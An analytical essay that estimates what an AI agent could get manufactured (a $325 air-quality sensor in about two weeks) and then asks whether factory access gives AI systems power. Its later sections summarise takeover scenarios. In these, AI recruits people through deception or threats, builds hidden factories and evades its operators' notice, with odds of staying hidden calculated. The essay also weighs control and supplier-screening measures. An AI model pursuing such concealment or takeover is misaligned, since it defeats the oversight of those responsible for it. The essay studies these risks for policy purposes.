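On November 10, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Google DeepMind tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik sorted loose metal brackets into the right containers with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind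 didn't disclose how long the trial ran, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line moved.

Manufacturers call this task kitting, which means getting parts ready for whoever assembles the car. The brackets are rigid, and the robot didn't have to fasten, plug in, solder or test anything. It could probably put the motor bracket in a tray, but nothing in the trial suggests that it could bolt the motor on. Another humanoid's task was even further from assembly. It moved 60 containers an hour in Siemens' logistics operations, and Siemens reports success rates above 90%.

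Robots do much worse at tasks that need nimble fingers. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own figures for the previous model, from July. That model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, probably because it had to line up the threads first. Google DeepMind says the new model raised success rates by 30 to 100%, depending on the task. Even a 100% increase would bring the success rate for screwing in a bulb to only 72%. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal and said that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently.

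*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous et al., 2026) comes closer to the work that the sensor needs. In it, researchers from Mimic Robotics and BMW trained a two-armed robot with humanlike hands on four jobs that people do by hand in car factories. Analog Devices tested a different robot on unplugging, cleaning and reconnecting data-centre cables.

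| Task | Success | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put foam covers into slots | 100% | 20 attempts, controlled cell | Chisari and colleagues |
| Sort metal brackets into containers | 96% | Real production lines, number of attempts undisclosed | Gasgoo |
| Mount a control unit on a bracket | 85% | 20 attempts, controlled cell | Chisari and colleagues |
| Insert a control unit into a fixture | 85% | 20 attempts, controlled cell | Chisari and colleagues |
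| Grasp a cable connector and plug it back in | 76% | 48 attempts, no neighbouring cables | He and colleagues |
| Clip a cable into three clips on a door panel | 61% | 18 attempts, controlled cell | Chisari and colleagues |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% | July 2026 model | Humanoid Guide |

These samples are small, so 17 successes in 20 attempts could plausibly reflect a true success rate anywhere from 64% to 95%. The robot's hardware matters too. The model from Mimic Robotics and BMW mounted the control unit only half the time on a second robot, which had simple two-finger grippers.

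Errors also multiply. If the sensor needed five operations and a robot managed each one 85% of the time, it would finish

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

of the sensors without a mistake, assuming that the errors are independent and the robot gets no second try. A factory could let it retry, or have a person rescue the failures, which is useful on a line with staff nearby.

For a one-off device, training is the bigger obstacle. Chisari and colleagues measured how often a robot succeeded with the foam covers after different amounts of demonstration, in which people steered it through the task. The success rate was 45% with one hour of demonstrations, 77.5% with two and 95% with eight. These demonstrations were in addition to a large body of earlier video that already included the task. Eight hours is very little by the standards of the field and would be worthwhile for a carmaker that fits thousands of covers,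 but not for plugging in one screen, which takes a person a few seconds.

Installation is even further beyond these robots' abilities, because every site is different. The sensor may have to go on a crumbling plaster wall, away from the cooker and within Wi-Fi range. The agent can choose the spot from photographs and explain which wall plug to use, but whoever lives there will probably have to drill the holes.

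## Time and cost of one device, from file to working unit

If everything worked the first time, one air-quality sensor would cost about $325 and take about two weeks. If the agent finds a mistake only after delivery, fixing it can easily take another two weeks.

### What the first sensor costs

Suppose the user lives in the United States. Their agent orders an assembled circuit board, a two-part nylon case and a machined aluminium wall bracket from JLC's websites, and buys the display ready-made.

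The board is the expensive part. The user needs one, but JLCPCB's minimum order is five boards, two of them assembled, according to Hack Club, a charity that helps teenagers build electronics. The Wi-Fi module can add to the cost, because the popular ESP32 modules can't go through Economic assembly, according to TechOverflow's *JLCPCB PCBA assembly price overview* (2024). At JLCPCB's prices from October 2026, Standard assembly costs about $24 more than Economic for a board with 20 kinds of component, half of them extended parts. The two largest charges are $30.60 for loading the components and $25.56 for set-up.

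JLC3DP's *Drastic Material Price Cuts and Adjusted Post-Processing Service Fees* (2025) lists a common nylon at $0.275 per gram. A case 65 mm square and 25 mm deep, with 2 mm walls, weighs about 30 grams. JLC3DP's *3D Printing on Demand* advertises machined parts from $5, but a bracket with several holes will probably cost more. The display price comes from a parts list in the issue of the magazine Silicon Chip that also contains Blythman's *How to Design PCBs, Part 3* (2026).

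| Item | Price | US duty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bare boards | $2.00 | $0.70 | JLCPCB's promotional price |
| Assembly of two boards | $73.48 | $25.72 | JLCPCB, October 2026 |
| Components for two boards | $80.00 | $28.00 | Assumed, including two $30 gas sensors |
| Two case halves | $8.25 | $3.30 | JLC3DP, August 2025 |
| Machined bracket | $20.00 | $18.00 | Assumed |
| Small display | $5.00 | – | Silicon Chip, February 2026 (A$7.50) |
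| Battery and screws | $10.00 | – | Assumed |
| Courier from China | $40.00 | – | Buyers' reports, mid-2026 |
| Postage for display and battery | $10.00 | – | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$248.73** | **$75.72** | **$324.45 altogether** |

The duties are the rates JLCPCB collects in advance, as listed in its *Policy Adjustments Due to U.S. Tariff on China* (2025, last updated in March 2026). They are 35% for circuit boards and assembly, 40% for nylon prints and 90% for machined aluminium. An agent that saw these rates might redesign the bracket as a bent steel part. SendCutSend's *Affordable Custom Laser Cut Parts* listed a small steel part with one bend at $10.31 in May 2025. SendCutSend makes its parts in the United States, so no import duty would apply, but shipping is free only on orders of $39 or more.

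These duties could change again. Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker* notes that a court ruled one of the new tariffs unlawful in May 2026, but the government appealed and could keep collecting it. Buyers also report very different charges. In the forum thread *Lead Time for JLCPCB Order?*, one American said an $80 order of assembled boards ended up costing $170 to $180, including about $40 for the courier and $40 in duty and fees. Another paid $9.59 for ten small boards in April 2026, with no import fees.

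A single sensor made this way costs more than four times as much as the Curious Electric Company's *Air Quality Monitor Kit*, which sells for $74.23. Custom manufacturing makes sense only if the user needs something the kit can't do.

### Two weeks per round

JLC prints the case and machines the bracket in about three days each, so both are ready before the board, which takes at least six. JLCPCB needs one day to make the bare board, at least four for Standard assembly, and one more to solder the battery connector by hand.

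| Days | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish the design, get quotes, fill in the order | Agent; the account holder approves payment |
| 2–8 | Make the board, case and bracket | Supplier |
| 9–12 | Ship the parts and clear customs | Courier |
| 13 | Put the sensor together | Person on site |
| 14 | Load software, test and calibrate | Agent, with the person on site |

Four days for shipping leaves room for a weekend or a short customs delay. *Build trust with fast international shipping from DHL Express* (Dominguez) advertises delivery to most major markets within three business days. The two-week total also fits the experience of iRobotics, a student group at the University of Illinois, which allows a week for making parts in China and a week for shipping them.

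JLCPCB's *U.S. Tariff Policy FAQ*, updated in October 2026, says that individual customers must pay duty in advance, but that customs may still ask the recipient for documents before the package arrives.

Cheaper shipping makes a round much longer. A buyer in trag's thread said that JLCPCB's $5 shipping, offered on orders below about $59, takes three to four weeks. A round would then last at least a month.

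### How errors add rounds

The sensor has five custom items that can be wrong: the bare board, the assembly files, the two halves of the case and the bracket. If each has a 90% chance of being right the first time, the chance that all five are is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Suppose each round of testing finds every fault, the agent reorders only the faulty items, and each new version again has a 90% chance of being right. After k rounds, an item with a chance p per round is still wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that all n items are right by then is

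(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

The expected number of rounds is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the chance that something is still wrong after k rounds:

E = Σ [1 − (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ]

For the sensor, this gives 1 + 0.410 + 0.049 + 0.005 + …, or about 1.46 rounds. The first term is 1 because every project needs a first round. There is a 41% chance of needing a second and a 5% chance of needing a third. At 14 days per round, the expected time is about 20 days.

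| Custom items | Chance each is right | All right first time | Expected rounds | Expected days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 1.46 | 20 |
| 5 | 70% | 17% | 2.39 | 34 |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 2.08 | 29 |
| 20 | 70% | 0.08% | 3.49 | 49 |

Quadrupling the number of items adds less time than lowering each item's chance of being right from 90% to 70%, because the agent can correct many items in the same round. To do this, it has to find out which items are wrong. If it knew only that a device with 20 items had failed, and had to redesign all 20 each round with a 70% chance of getting each one right, it would need about 1,250 rounds on average, or 48 years.

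The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. If the agent misreads the width of the board, both halves of the case will be wrong. It may repeat a mistake in the second version because it still misunderstands the data sheet, or it may do better because it learned from the test. A dead board can also hide other faults, so one round won't always find everything. For example, nobody can discover that heat from the processor distorts the gas readings until the processor runs.

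Some faults don't come from the files. Blythman describes checking the direction of a capacitor four times before ordering assembled boards. It looked right in JLCPCB's preview, but the boards arrived with the capacitors backwards. JLCPCB replied that the preview isn't completely accurate and that customers have to ask for pictures before manufacturing starts. An agent should ask for them on every order. In another batch, a faulty set of USB chips stopped the boards from working until someone removed two resistors.

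The same calculation applies to software, but each round is far shorter. If an agent can run a program and see the result in 30 seconds, it can make 40,320 attempts in the two weeks that one sensor takes. A method that works 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, which is 50 minutes for the program and almost four years for the sensor. So an agent that gets good results in software by trying things until one works may do badly at hardware.

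A corrected board would cost about $250 with new components, duty and courier. A new half of the case costs under $6 with duty, but getting it quickly adds $40.

### What professional boards suggest

A 90% chance of success looks optimistic for complicated boards. *Xpedition updated for schematic verification and DFT* (Dempsey, 2018) cites a study by the research firm Lifecycle Insights that found an average of 2.9 "spins" per project, each costing $44,000 and taking 8.5 days. Siemens' *Design today, reuse tomorrow* (2026) also attributes a figure of 2.9 to Lifecycle Insights, but describes it as the number of *respins* before volume production, each taking about two weeks and costing more than $28,000 in materials.

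The average of 2.9 per board could include the first version or count only the corrections after it. If it includes the first version, and every version has the same chance of being right, that chance is 1/2.9, or 34%. If it counts only corrections, the chance is 1/3.9, or 26%.

Both figures reflect more than design errors. Design007 Magazine pointed out in 2020 that many companies budget for two or three respins so they can release a design sooner. Companies also change their minds about what a product should do. Siemens sells software meant to prevent respins, so it benefits from a high number. A survey in Circuits Assembly's *Among PCB Design, Raises Are Up, Benefits Are Down* found that nearly 60% of designers produce one to five respins a year, but it doesn't give the number of boards they design, so it can't show how often a board needs a respin.

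The air-quality sensor is much simpler than most of these boards. It can also use ready-made modules for the hardest parts, as the board in PCBWay's *Project Aura AQ Sensor Hub PCB v1.1* does. The first batch of that board connects to a finished air sensor through an adapter, and its makers report that the main connections work, though they are still testing it. For a board like this, a 70% to 90% chance seems reasonable if a competent person checks the design. If the bare board had only the 34% chance and the other four items kept their 90%, the sensor would need about three rounds, or six weeks.

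### Ways to shorten the loop

Checking the design before ordering is by far the cheapest way to save time. The agents in *EDA Bench* cost roughly $5 per board, so many reviews and simulations could cost less than one courier delivery. If these checks raised each item's chance of working from 70% to 90%, they would save 13 days on average. Siemens, which sells manufacturability software, claims in a fact sheet that the software reduces respins by an average of 57%.

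The agent can also order several versions at once. If it orders two independent versions of every item, and each is 70% likely to be right, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The expected time falls from 34 days to 20. A second pair of case halves with a slightly wider gap around the board costs less than $12 with duty and fits in the same parcel, so the agent should nearly always order one. A second circuit board design costs more, because JLCPCB charges $25.56 for each additional design on a panel with Standard assembly, before components and duty. Extra versions help only if the agent knows what it is unsure about, because two boards based on the same misreading will both fail.

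Making a board easy to repair can avoid another round of manufacturing. In her jessfraz post, Frazelle wanted to be able to measure the power supplies, recover the software and reach parts with a soldering iron. She also put off paying for a matte-black finish until she knew the boards worked. An agent could take the same precautions at almost no cost, but it would need someone to solder any repairs.

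Local suppliers shorten each round. Altium's *PCB Manufacturers Offering the Shortest Turnaround Times* lists a company that makes boards in 24 to 72 hours, and Stratasys Direct's *MJF 3D Printing Service* offers nylon parts in as few as three days. If fast assembly cut each round to a week, the sensor would take about 10 days on average instead of 20.

That speed is expensive. For an order of 1,000, Altium's *PCB/PCBA Cost Comparison in the US Versus China* prices a bare board at $10.47 in the United States and $0.83 in China. Placing each component costs 18.5 cents in the United States and 4.8 cents in China. The gap may be quite different for an order of two boards. For the bracket, an online estimator from RivCut, an American machine shop, gives an estimate of $65 to $95 for a small part, while the Chinese one costs $38 with duty.

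Paying for speed is often clearly worth it for a company. An engineer told I-Connect007 about a project that cost nearly $2 million a week, on which managers had refused to spend $5,000 to get a prototype board a week sooner. EMA Design Automation, which sells design software, estimates that fabrication, components and assembly make up only 20% of the cost of a respin (a revised version of a board), and that much of the rest is engineers' time. An agent costs almost nothing while it waits, so its user may reasonably choose the slow, cheap supplier.

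### Removing the person on site

JLCPCB could load the sensor's software and test the board for about $40 if each job took an hour, but a finished sensor requires a contract manufacturer. The calendar below uses Altium's three-week estimate for a small assembly order, and the other times are assumptions.

| Days | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Finish the design, write assembly and test instructions | Agent |
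| 3–9 | Get a quote and agree a contract | Agent and supplier; the user signs |
| 10–30 | Buy the parts and assemble the board | Supplier |
| 31–33 | Put the sensor together and test it | Supplier |
| 34–35 | Check photographs and readings | Agent |
| 36–39 | Ship the finished sensor | Courier |

The first round takes 39 days instead of 14. A correction repeats only days 10 to 35, which adds 26 days. If each of five items has a 90% chance of being right on each attempt, the device needs an average of 0.46 corrections. The expected time is then 39 + 0.46 × 26, or about 51 days, compared with 20 with a person on site. A factory that kept spare parts could make corrections faster.

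If the contract manufacturer charged $2,000 to prepare the job, the $325 sensor would cost more than $2,300. A local technician charging $50 an hour could assemble and test it in two hours for $100, and could also mount it on the wall.

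## Whether access to factories gives an AI system power

An AI agent with $325 and a person to help can get one air-quality sensor made in about two weeks. Few people would call that power, but some writers on AI risk argue that a much more capable AI could overpower humanity by ordering goods and recruiting people over the internet. Others reply that even a very capable AI would depend on factories, laws and institutions that people control. Both sides make assumptions about buying things from strangers, and on-demand manufacturing is a good place to test them, although neither side wrote about machine shops or circuit-board makers.

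### Goods ordered by message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published "AGI Ruin" in 2022. The version on MIRI's website describes a scenario in which an AI far smarter than any person emails DNA sequences to companies that send back proteins. The AI bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins, which form a microscopic factory. The factory builds machines that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone.

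The argument has five premises:

1. The AI can design things that nobody can design today.
2. It has an internet connection or some other way to affect the world.
3. Companies will make and ship what its files describe.
4. Somebody will combine the deliveries without knowing what they are for.
5. The result works, and can then make whatever else the AI needs.

On-demand manufacturing makes the argument's middle premises look reasonable. JLC fills millions of small orders a year, Xometry's workshops don't know the final product, and a technician who assembles gadgets for $50 an hour may not ask many questions. But no part ordered from these services can build another factory. The argument depends mostly on the AI's design ability and on machinery that copies itself, and orders for brackets and circuit boards provide almost no evidence about either.

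Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound because he expects a superintelligence to find something better. Showing that this route wouldn't work therefore wouldn't refute his broader claim, which also makes that claim hard to test. He recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Fewer people said so after AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. This is a fair reason not to assume that AI will never be able to design what it can't design today.

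The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario also has to succeed in very few attempts, since each one involves making and shipping something. He argues that a much smarter system would need less evidence than people do. This would reduce the number of attempts, but each parcel would take just as long to arrive.

### Money, numbers and recruited people

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky tries to reach a similar conclusion without superintelligence. The only capability he assumes is that AI systems can do anything a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. His other premises are that there would be a huge number of them, that they would earn a lot of money, and that they would cooperate against humanity. He doesn't argue for the last premise, but asks what would happen if it were true.

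He gets the number of AIs from the computing power needed to create one. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that did the training could then run the AI for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky puts that at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The inputs come from a forecasting report and are only illustrative.

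These AIs would still need somewhere safe from people who wanted to switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises. The allies would rent servers and buy property for a "headquarters" with its own factories. Because it would officially belong to people, the authorities might struggle to recognise the danger. The AIs would then expand it and build military equipment until governments hesitated to attack. He adds that AIs might sign some contracts and make payments themselves if the other party were willing.

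People recruited by an AI agent would supply nearly everything it lacks when it orders a part, including a legal name, a delivery address and physical labor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects AI to act through others. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines powerful AI as having no body of its own but being able to order materials and direct people.

Running many copies of an AI system helps less with manufacturing than with research. A million copies could check a million designs at once, but if each ordered one part, the orders would fill JLC's factories for more than 17 days at the 2025 rate. The AIs Karnofsky describes could pay for more factories, but factories take time to build and need people to run them.

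### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing but deny that this must give AI power, because people and organisations decide what a system may control.

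Part of their argument is about speed. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes have serious consequences. Hardware development is slow for a similar reason, since each attempt at the sensor takes two weeks.

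Companies can control an AI system by auditing and monitoring it, giving it only the access it needs, and installing automatic cut-offs. They can also require it to perform well on minor tasks before giving it important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

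Slow adoption of AI is a weak barrier to an agent that only needs to buy parts. SendCutSend and JLCPCB already organised their factories around uploaded files to serve human customers. They don't have to adopt AI to sell a bracket to an agent, and they don't test new customers for trustworthiness first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover the weapons factories in Karnofsky's scenario.

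Their main critics think adoption will be fast anyway. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but the article cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also says that a superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. However, it acknowledges that adoption faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories.

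Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, points out that AI's effects could be gradual at first but not stay gradual. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. His *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted their essay on government intervention, which describes him as worried about dangerous abilities that even AI developers don't anticipate.

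Narayanan and Kapoor answered the AI Futures Project in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is true of the limits imposed by customs offices and couriers, but people can remove such limits. JLCPCB has raised its cap on small assembly orders and now imports customers' components for them, presumably to win business. Both changes also make ordering easier for agents.

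*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, says that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. Both sides also agree that the world would not be normal if companies built and deployed such AI within ten years. They disagree about control. The AI Futures Project expects most methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to hold and think strong AGI would need slow practice in the real world.

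### One object, a batch and a production line

The power a factory gives its customer depends heavily on how much the customer needs. Suppose a technician takes two hours to assemble and test one sensor, and a practised factory worker takes 15 minutes.

| | One sensor | 1,000 sensors | A million sensors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would notice | Perhaps only the person who assembles it | The contract manufacturer, component distributors, whoever signs the contract | Also workers, landlords, banks, tax and customs officials |
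| Who could stop it | The service, the payment company, the person on site | The manufacturer, a key supplier, the signer | Also courts and governments |
| Assembly labour | 2 hours | 250 hours | About 125 full-time workers |

Ordering one object is easy, and probably nobody will investigate if it looks ordinary. But a single object gives an AI much power only if it can have very large effects, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. A sensor, a bracket or a small robot can't do much alone.

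Ordering a batch requires negotiating a contract with a factory, whose engineers ask questions. OpenAI got its prototypes made quickly, but it had its own staff and reputation to support the order. A shortage of one small part can also halt production, as nearly happened with Andrew Huang's pocket computers.

Sustained production gives many more people a chance to refuse than a single order does. A factory needs electricity, repairs, workers and new components every week, and losing any of these could stop it. The AI headquarters Karnofsky describes would need sustained production, because even a hundred drones wouldn't deter an army.

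However, people can notice a factory without understanding what it is for. Workers, banks and tax officials see thousands of ordinary factories, and they have no reason to object to one that has a human owner, pays its bills and makes legal goods. Karnofsky's argument is strongest for factories like these. It is weaker for factories that make weapons, because in many countries manufacturers of military goods must register or get a licence.

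### Who the agent is working for

A willing user can supply most of what an AI agent lacks by opening the account, approving the payment, receiving the box and plugging in the cables. The AI mainly adds design skill and persistence. If the user wants something harmful, this is ordinary misuse, in which a person gains power with the AI's help. Identity checks do little to prevent it if the person uses a real name and has a clean record.

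An agent acting against its operators has a much harder job. It has to find money, a name and an address, and then keep the project from people who may be reading its logs. Delays therefore matter far more. If its operators have a chance q of discovering the project on any given day, the chance that it stays hidden for n days is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q, the operators' chance of noticing the agent on any given day, is 2%, a made-up figure. The agent then has a 75% chance of getting through the sensor's first 14-day round unnoticed, a 45% chance of lasting the 39 days that a contract manufacturer might take, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of lasting a year of production. The calculation assumes that each day's chance is independent, which favors the operators, because they may never notice the agent if they aren't looking in the right place.

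Recruitment makes the two cases harder to separate. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, that limit would hardly matter for a few hours of assembly, because a technician who gets a normal wage for a normal-looking job isn't acting against their own interests, as far as they know. Buying a factory and hiding its real purpose for years is much more to ask of someone, and Karnofsky's argument depends on people who will do it.

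### What better models would change

Better models should make fewer design errors. For the sensor, that could cut the average time from as much as 34 days to 14, but no further, because even a design without errors still has to be manufactured and delivered.

Paperwork should also get easier, since better agents will make fewer mistakes on forms and in replies to factories. But unless the law changes, even a flawless agent will need a person or company to be legally responsible for each form.

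Licences, shipping times and factory capacity don't depend on how good the model is. An agent can write an excellent application, but an official decides whether to grant the licence. It can pay for a faster courier, but delivery still takes time. It can outbid other customers for a factory's time, but the price rises as it needs more, and new machines take months to install.

Tacit knowledge, such as the feel of a cable latch, might or might not limit an AI system's power. Narayanan and Kapoor think it slows AI down in every industry, but an AI that watched thousands of workers through cameras could learn some of it.

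### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, start with such cameras and argue that advanced AI could remove the shortage of manual labour in three stages.

Davidson and Hadshar first consider AI directing human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can watch and advise each of them. They estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and better-run organisations about three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might also double the manual workforce. Multiplying these factors gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in output. An agent that tells somebody where to put a multimeter probe is already directing human work on a tiny scale.

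In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works as well as a person. A labourer earns about $40,000 a year, and they value the robot's work at six times that because it runs day and night and is twice as productive. The robot would pay for itself in

$100,000 / $240,000 per year ≈ 0.42 years

or five months. New robots would also need new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper AI labour brings it back to about one. A second method, based on how much US factories produce relative to the value of their buildings and equipment, also gives roughly a year. The last doubling of the world's robots took six.

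The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines that might double in number within days or weeks. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI reaches this stage directly by ordering proteins. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to come first, though they allow that AI might develop nanotechnology sooner.

The speed depends heavily on the first doubling, and one of their appendices suggests "a few years" instead of one. Suppose robots become twice as easy to make after every three doublings, in line with past progress across the whole economy. If the first doubling takes d years, nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase, take

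3d + 3d/2 + 3d/4 = 5.25d

years. That is about 5 years if d is one, and almost 16 if it is three. Governments would have far more time to respond in the second case.

Davidson and Hadshar call their work rough and list several reasons for doubt. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and regulation or human choice could slow everything down. If one essential kind of machine is slow to improve, it could hold up all the others. Davidson and Hadshar think raw materials are unlikely to be the bottleneck. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, does include limits from natural resources, however, and also considers whether authoritarian governments might industrialise faster.

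The tenfold figure may also be too high. The best firms owe part of their lead to better equipment, which advice can't supply, and Davidson and Hadshar allow for this only roughly. The robots in the second stage don't exist yet, and current ones still have trouble clipping a cable into a car door.

Even if the forecast is right, more production wouldn't automatically give AI more power. A customer who orders from a robot factory has no more control over it than a JLCPCB customer has over JLCPCB's factories today. The AI that runs the factory, however, can decide what gets made. JLC says that AI already drives its order verification and scheduling, so any AI that gained power through factories might well do so from inside them. Both camps in the joint statement oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems.

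### Using suppliers as a point of control

Governments could try to limit what AI can do in the physical world by regulating the companies that sell to it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach to prevent biological weapons. They want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, because such checks work whether or not the buyer used AI. They don't extend the proposal to machined parts or circuit boards, where it would be less effective.

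Their own reason for doubting that AI models can prevent misuse explains why. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, and a workshop asked to make a bracket can't tell what it will be used for. Moving the check from the model to the supplier doesn't provide that context, although the supplier does learn who paid and where the parcel went.

Supplier checks could catch controlled items, parts with distinctive shapes and buyers who can't show who they are. They would probably miss ordinary parts bought by a real person for a bad purpose. They would be most useful against an AI agent acting without its operators' knowledge, because it would have to borrow or invent an identity, or recruit somebody. A recruited buyer would pass the identity check, but investigators would then have that person's name.

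The cost of screening depends on whether the service checks orders or customers. Spending two minutes on each of JLC's 57,000 daily orders would take 1,900 hours a day, or about 240 full-time workers. Checking each of its 9.5 million registered users once, at an assumed $2 each, would cost $19 million, less than 1.5% of JLC's 2025 revenue. After that, the company would only have to check new users.

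Restrictions would also burden ordinary customers in other ways. Five circuit boards can cost $2, so even a small charge per order would matter to hobbyists. Some teenagers and people without accepted identity documents would lose access, and honest customers would wait while staff investigated false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions need a stronger justification when they burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, or when nobody has yet shown that the harm is real. A rule that applied to every buyer of brackets would need that stronger justification on both grounds.

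A narrower rule could require a named, verified person to take responsibility for each account an agent uses, and require the service to keep its records for several years. Most customers already give a name and a card number, so they would notice little difference. But services would have trouble telling which accounts agents use, so they might have to apply the rule to everyone. The rule would also need agreement between countries, since an American law wouldn't bind a factory in Shenzhen that sells to a customer in Brazil.
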